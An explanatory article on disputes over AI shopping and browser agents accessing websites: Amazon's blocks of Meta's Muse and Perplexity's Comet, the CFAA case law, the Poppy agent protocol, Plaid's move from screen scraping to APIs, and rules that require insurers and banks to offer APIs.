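In September 2026 Amazon also blocked Muse, a *personal agent* that Meta had launched that month. A personal agent deals with businesses on behalf of one consumer. Amazon complained that Muse didn't identify itself, that Meta had never said Muse would visit the store, and that Muse appeared to capture and store customers' credentials, according to The Next Web's *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse and accuses Perplexity of misleading a court* (2026). Meta had already said that Muse can't see passwords or payment methods, because it uses them from secure storage.

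Any company whose website has customer accounts could share these concerns. Fraud checks depend partly on how a visitor behaves, so they may work less well when the visitor is software. If an agent orders the wrong thing, the customer will probably complain to the shop, which may have to pay for the return. A company also can't give agents narrower permissions than people have unless it can recognise them.

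Amazon also has a commercial reason to block shopping agents. *Meta and Amazon discuss ending Muse shopping bot blockade* (Herrera, 2026) reported that advertising brings Amazon $68.6 billion, nearly 10% of its yearly revenue, and that a shopping agent could skip the adverts. Perplexity had made a similar argument in court, saying that "AI agents don’t have eyeballs to see the pervasive advertising", according to MediaPost's *Judge Bans Perplexity Shopping Agent From Amazon*. Amazon's executives also worry that agents will weaken its relationship with shoppers. The security concerns may still be sincere, but better password storage alone is unlikely to satisfy Amazon.

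Perplexity argues that an agent has the same permissions as the user who sends it, according to Search Engine Journal. People already delegate this way, such as when an assistant books flights through an executive's account. Amazon compares agents to food delivery apps, which it says should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. That comparison is imperfect, because someone who sends an agent to Amazon is already Amazon's customer and is using their own account. But an agent isn't quite like a human assistant either, because the company behind it may be signed in to thousands of accounts at once, and one security failure could expose them all.

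### What US law says

A website's terms of service are a contract with the account holder. If they forbid agents, the website's owner can close the account of someone who uses one, or sue them for breach of contract. The contract doesn't necessarily bind the company that made the agent, so website owners have also turned to the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, which prohibits intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation. It is a criminal law, but a company can also sue under it if it can show at least $5,000 in losses.

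The leading case on logging in with a user's permission is *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, which the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, decided in 2016. Power Ventures ran a site that brought people's social media accounts together. Its users let it into their Facebook accounts, where it collected data and sent messages. Facebook sent a letter telling it to stop and blocked its internet addresses, but Power Ventures got around the block. The court held that breaking the terms of use would not by itself have violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), but that continuing after Facebook had expressly withdrawn permission did, even though users had consented.

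Amazon tried to apply the same reasoning to Perplexity. It contacted Perplexity's chief executive twice in September 2025 and formally demanded that the company stop on 31 October, according to PPC Land's *Court blocks Perplexity's Comet browser from Amazon's accounts*. Perplexity declined to label its agent with a *user-agent string*, a line of text in which a browser identifies itself, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026). The label would have let Amazon recognise and block the agent. Amazon sued in November. On 9 March 2026, District Judge Maxine Chesney relied on *Power Ventures* and ordered Perplexity to keep its Comet browser out of Amazon users' accounts while the case continued.

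The Ninth Circuit overturned that order on 4 August, mainly because of how Comet works. The browser runs on the user's computer. When the user asks for a product, the agent sends a screenshot of the page to Perplexity's servers, which return an instruction such as where to click. The browser carries it out. Amazon's own expert conceded that Perplexity's servers sent no direct requests to Amazon, according to PPC Land's *Perplexity fights back*.

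At the hearing, Judge Eric Tung had suggested a view less favourable to Perplexity, Stockopedia reported, in which the user might be giving Perplexity the key and Perplexity then entering Amazon's computers. The court decided instead that the user enters, using the agent as a tool. The CFAA applies to a person who gains access, and software isn't a person. The judges also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make ordinary users criminals for helping Perplexity get in. Where a criminal law is ambiguous, courts are supposed to read it in the defendant's favour.

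The digital-rights group EFF had argued for this outcome and called the decision legally and technically right. EFF may be right about the statute, but the distinction has odd results. If the same model made the same clicks in the same account from a browser on Perplexity's servers, Amazon would have the same concerns about fraud and advertising, but Perplexity would be in a weaker legal position.

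*Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, advises companies that make agents to avoid direct connections between their own computers and the websites their agents visit. Anon's technology fits this advice poorly, because Anon ran the browser on its own infrastructure unless a developer supplied one.

| | Which computer contacts the website | What the owner did | What the courts have held |
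|---|---|---|---|
| Power Ventures | The company's own | Sent a demand to stop and blocked it | Violated the CFAA after the demand |
| Perplexity's Comet | The user's | Sent warnings and a demand to stop, then sued | Perplexity probably didn't "access" Amazon |
| Meta's Muse | A virtual machine run by Meta | Blocked it | No ruling reported |
| Anon's browser agents | Anon's, by default | Varies by website | No ruling reported |

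The Ninth Circuit said it was not creating a general legal regime for AI agents, and it left open other claims against Perplexity, such as wrongful interference with Amazon's property or business. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, points out that the court distinguished *Power Ventures* without overruling it. According to a footnote, Amazon can still regulate its users through its terms of service. In comments on the same post, the blog's owner, Eric Goldman, asks whether Amazon could now sue those users. Suing them would be bad publicity, so Amazon seems much more likely to close their accounts.

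Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider on 18 August, according to FindLaw. The court refused on 10 September, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports. Amazon then filed an amended complaint on 21 September, accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals judges. The lawsuit therefore continues in the district court, and the August decision decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win on the hacking claims as they then stood.

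### Amazon's block of Muse

The August ruling lifted an order against Perplexity but didn't require Amazon to let any agent in. Amazon asked Meta to remove Amazon from Meta's Muse assistant, and Meta declined. On the evening of Sunday 20 September, people who sent Muse to Amazon's store began to see a notice that "continued access by an unauthorized AI agent" violated the conditions they had accepted.

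Meta's position is somewhat ironic, since Meta itself, then called Facebook, established the *Power Ventures* rule. Muse looks more like Power Ventures than Comet does. Deutscher (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse agent from shopping on users’ behalf* that each copy of Muse runs in a virtual machine, a computer simulated in software, that Meta keeps separate from its other systems. If Meta had kept sending Muse to Amazon after the block, the Perplexity ruling might not have protected it.

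Amazon and Meta have since been negotiating. Herrera reported on 25 November that the companies had met several times, that they disagreed mainly over search results and advertising, and that both chief executives would probably have to approve a deal. More than 10 million people had set up Muse by October, and Meta says shopping is its most common use. That gives Amazon a reason to settle. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said in November that outside agents might be allowed in if they offered a "fair exchange of value". Permission therefore now depends partly on commercial terms, which the CFAA was never meant to settle.

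### A clinic on an insurer's portal

These cases apply only loosely to a business that uses its own account on a partner's website. Like an Amazon shopper, the clinic can argue that it is entitled to use the account and has chosen the tool. But the judges' concern for consumers carries less weight when both sides are companies with a contract. The Ninth Circuit's reasoning also may not help if Sierra runs the browser on its own servers.

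Portals' contract terms probably matter more than the CFAA. Many restrict sharing a login or using automated software, and some require a separate account for each employee. An insurer that objects can suspend the account without suing, and the clinic then has to file its requests by phone or fax until the insurer restores access. Losing access to a major insurer's portal would hurt a clinic much more than losing an Amazon account hurts a shopper.

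Insurers also have different reasons from Amazon for objecting. They sell little or no advertising on their portals, and a correctly completed form costs them less than a phone call. But the portals contain medical records, and a faulty agent could file hundreds of wrong requests overnight. Insurers may also be reluctant to make expensive treatment easier to request, though they probably wouldn't give that as a reason.

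A lender can best protect itself by writing to the insurers and title companies it deals with, explaining that an agent will use its account, and requesting a login with limited rights. Some will refuse, but it's better to find out before thousands of loans depend on the connection, because *Power Ventures* shows that a company's legal position becomes much worse if its agent carries on after the site's owner has objected. Neither Sierra nor Anon has said whether its agents identify themselves to portals or whether it seeks the owners' permission.

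### A standard for letting agents in

On 6 October 2026, a month before the Anon deal, Sierra and Meta announced the *Personal Agent Protocol*, or "Poppy". It is an open standard for how a personal agent contacts a company, shows who it represents and finds out what it may do.

Suppose a patient's dental insurer has adopted the standard, and she asks her personal agent whether her insurance covers a crown. The agent first fetches a small file called poppy.json from a fixed address on the insurer's website. The file lists the insurer's name, its sign-in address, and the ways agents can interact with the insurer. These can include APIs, ordinary web pages and the insurer's *company agent*, an agent that a business runs to deal with its customers, such as one built on Sierra.

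The agent can start as a guest and might ask which plans cover crowns, just as a visitor could read the insurer's public pages. To learn about this patient's cover, it needs her to sign in through OAuth on the insurer's own page, where she chooses whether it may read her account, make changes, or both. The insurer decides which permissions she can grant. It could let agents look up benefits but not change the address where it sends payments.

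After she signs in, the agent has access until she or the insurer withdraws it. The same session covers API calls, conversations and web pages. If the agent has to use the website, its browser proves which session it belongs to, and the insurer can apply the patient's permissions on every page. In a conversation, each side states whether a person or an AI is speaking.

This would remove several of Amazon's complaints about Muse. The agent would no longer pass as a person or need the password, and Amazon could restrict it. But the standard from Sierra and Meta doesn't address the dispute over money or give companies a reason to accept agents. Amazon could adopt it and still allow agents only to search, or demand a commission before letting them buy.

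### Adoption and gaps

*Sierra announces Personal Agent Protocol, an open standard for personal AI agents* (Dina, 2026) lists the other launch partners as Genesys, Instinct, Rocket, Shopify, Stripe and Walmart. Walmart is the most interesting of these because a large competitor that welcomes agents could put pressure on Amazon. Rocket plans to let Muse help people find a home and then arrange the financing. The list includes neither Amazon nor any health insurer. A company can be a partner without having opened its site to agents, so the list is better evidence of interest than of use.

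Sierra published version 0.1 of the standard on 9 October. Lane (2026), in *Poppy Arrived Through The Platforms*, counted four drafts within a month, so a company that built software for the first draft may have to adjust it for version 1.0. Fast revision is normal for a new standard, but it gives banks and insurers, which change their systems slowly, a reason to wait.

Version 0.1 left payments for a later extension. It offered the user a simple but coarse choice between reading and making changes. A patient who wants her agent to book an appointment may not want it to cancel her policy, and she would depend on the insurer to separate the two. The standard's published features also don't specify who pays when an authorized agent does the wrong thing.

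Several other standards overlap with Poppy. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol lets a website check which agent is visiting, and Stripe and Shopify support both. *Poppy vs MCP, A2A, UCP, ACP, TAP* (2026), from the independent tracker poppy.md, describes how a shop might use Visa's standard to identify the agent, Poppy to learn which customer sent it and what it may change, and a third standard to take the payment. It predicts that some of these standards will merge or fall out of use.

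Poppy's closest rival is *PACT*, the Personal Agent Consent & Trust Protocol. Sierra's competitor Decagon launched it with Instinct, which also backs Poppy, on the same day that Poppy launched. Like Poppy, PACT deals with consent, and it focuses on a personal agent talking to a company's agent. By 11 October PACT had become a contribution to Poppy's working group, "at least on paper", in the words of poppy.md. Merging the two would spare businesses from supporting two ways of asking a customer the same question. It would also keep Sierra from controlling a standard that its competitors need, or at least make that harder.

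### Does Poppy conflict with Anon's method?

Personal Agent Protocol's *An open protocol for every company and every personal agent* objects that a company today can only shut an agent out or let it log in as the customer and do anything she can. Companies then try to detect agents, and agents try to avoid detection. The protocol's designers don't think this can last.

Anon's main technique let an agent do everything the user could do on a portal, without the portal owner's agreement. Sierra had criticised this technique a month before it bought Anon.

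The two projects cover different traffic, however. Poppy is for personal agents that visit companies, including Sierra's own customers. Anon's technology would send agents from companies such as a lender or a clinic to other organisations' websites. An insurer that adopts Poppy for patients may therefore still have nothing similar for clinics. Poppy's designers could extend it to clinics, since much of the same technology would work, but a clinic would need finer permissions for its different employees and patients.

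Poppy also lets a personal agent sign in with the user's email and password if the company allows it. The difference from Anon's method is that the company has agreed to the sign-in.

Wanting limited permissions everywhere is therefore consistent with using a full login where nothing better exists. But Poppy rests on the principle that companies choose what agents may do on their sites. Sierra would break that principle if it sent agents into portals whose owners had refused them, or disguised the agents so that the owners couldn't choose. Agents that identified themselves and stopped when told to would respect it.

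Sierra has a strong commercial reason to respect a website's refusal. Its customers include large insurers and banks, which own many of the portals that its other customers need. Sierra can't easily sell Cigna an agent for its phone lines while sending unwelcome agents into Cigna's website on a clinic's behalf. Sierra could also ask the insurers it already works with to open a direct connection for agents. A smaller browser-agent company would find it harder to get insurers to discuss this.

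### What happened with Plaid

Anon's founders took Plaid as their model, and Plaid also began by logging in as the customer. A customer connecting a budgeting app typed her bank username and password into Plaid's form. Plaid's software then signed in to the bank's website as her and copied her balances and transactions, a practice called *screen scraping*. This worked without the banks' cooperation, but it broke when they changed their sites, and it left another company holding the customer's password.

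The banks complained about Plaid much as Amazon complains about Muse. They couldn't easily tell Plaid from a thief with a stolen password, and they couldn't limit what it saw. In 2018 JPMorgan Chase and Plaid agreed to replace passwords with tokens and a direct connection, and other large banks made similar agreements. Customers also sued Plaid, saying its login screens looked like their banks' own. Plaid denied wrongdoing but agreed to pay $58 million, and a court approved the settlement in 2022.

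Scraping came first and probably helped bring about the APIs. Once millions of people were using apps that depended on it, a bank that blocked Plaid would have angered its own customers, so offering a safer connection was the better choice. Browser agents could have the same effect on insurers. If a third of an insurer's requests arrive through agents clicking on its portal, the insurer has good reason to build them an API.

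But an API also lets its owner control access and charge for it. In 2025 Plaid agreed to pay JPMorgan for customers' data, seven years after the two had agreed on the direct connection. Sierra earns a fixed fee for each finished case, so it would have to absorb such charges or pass them on.

Plaid's business survived the change because its customers were paying for connected accounts and didn't much care how Plaid connected them. Similarly, Sierra sells completed loans and authorisations, so it can switch from a portal to an API whenever one becomes available. Switching would make its code for that portal worthless but its product cheaper to run.

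### Rules that require APIs

Governments can also require direct connections. In January 2024, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, the US agency that runs the big public health insurance programmes, issued a rule that requires the insurers it covers to offer a prior authorisation API, generally from 1 January 2027. Through the API, a clinic's software can check whether a knee scan needs approval, find out which documents the insurer requires, send the request and receive the decision.

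The rule covers Medicare Advantage plans, Medicaid, the public children's insurance programme, and plans sold on the federal insurance marketplace. It doesn't cover the employer plans through which close to half of Americans get their insurance, and as issued it left out prescription drugs. Many insurers sell both covered plans and employer plans, and may well use the same API for both. In June 2025 the insurers' trade group AHIP announced that many of its members had voluntarily committed to standardise electronic requests by 2027, including for employer plans.

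Even after insurers meet their deadline, clinics can't use the API until their own software supports it. They may still need the portal for unusual cases, such as when an insurer asks for another document or the clinic appeals. The rule should therefore gradually remove a good part of the routine work that browser agents now do for clinics, with the smallest reduction for patients with employer plans.

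The rule for banks has been harder to put into effect. In October 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau ordered banks to share customers' data, free of charge, with apps that the customers choose. The largest banks were originally due to comply by April 2026. Banks sued at once. In 2025, under new leadership, the Bureau came to oppose its own rule and began to rewrite it, and that October a federal court in Kentucky barred it from enforcing the rule until the rewrite was finished. That left access to bank data dependent on private agreements like Plaid's with JPMorgan. It would therefore be risky for a company to rely on a legal deadline for APIs.

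### Which portals will remain

The main obstacle to APIs is that a portal's owner pays for one, while its visitors get most of the benefit. Suppose a county office answers 3,000 property searches a year for lenders, and an API would cost it $50,000. If a browser agent can do each search for $2, the lenders together spend $6,000 a year. Even if they paid the county all of that instead, it would need more than eight years to recover the cost, and no single lender has much reason to organise the others. AI has made programming cheaper, so the cost of building an API will fall, but the county still has to approve the project, secure the connection and maintain it.

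Other portals will last because their owners like them. A company may want visitors to see its offers, or may benefit when a request takes effort. Some owners run old software that nobody wants to change. Others will build an API for the common cases and leave the rest to the website, since adding a form that ten people use each month to the API is rarely worthwhile. Capable browser agents also slightly weaken the case for an API, because an owner can tell its partners that their agents can already use the site.

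APIs will probably come first to the busiest portals, where owners have the most to save and regulators are most likely to step in. Those are also the best portals for a browser agent, because the work of learning a site's quirks is spread over thousands of tasks. That will leave agents with many sites that each get little use, the kind of work Anon decided in 2025 was hardest to justify. Sierra can make money on those sites only if its agents can handle an unfamiliar portal with far less preparation than Silna's staff put into each one today.
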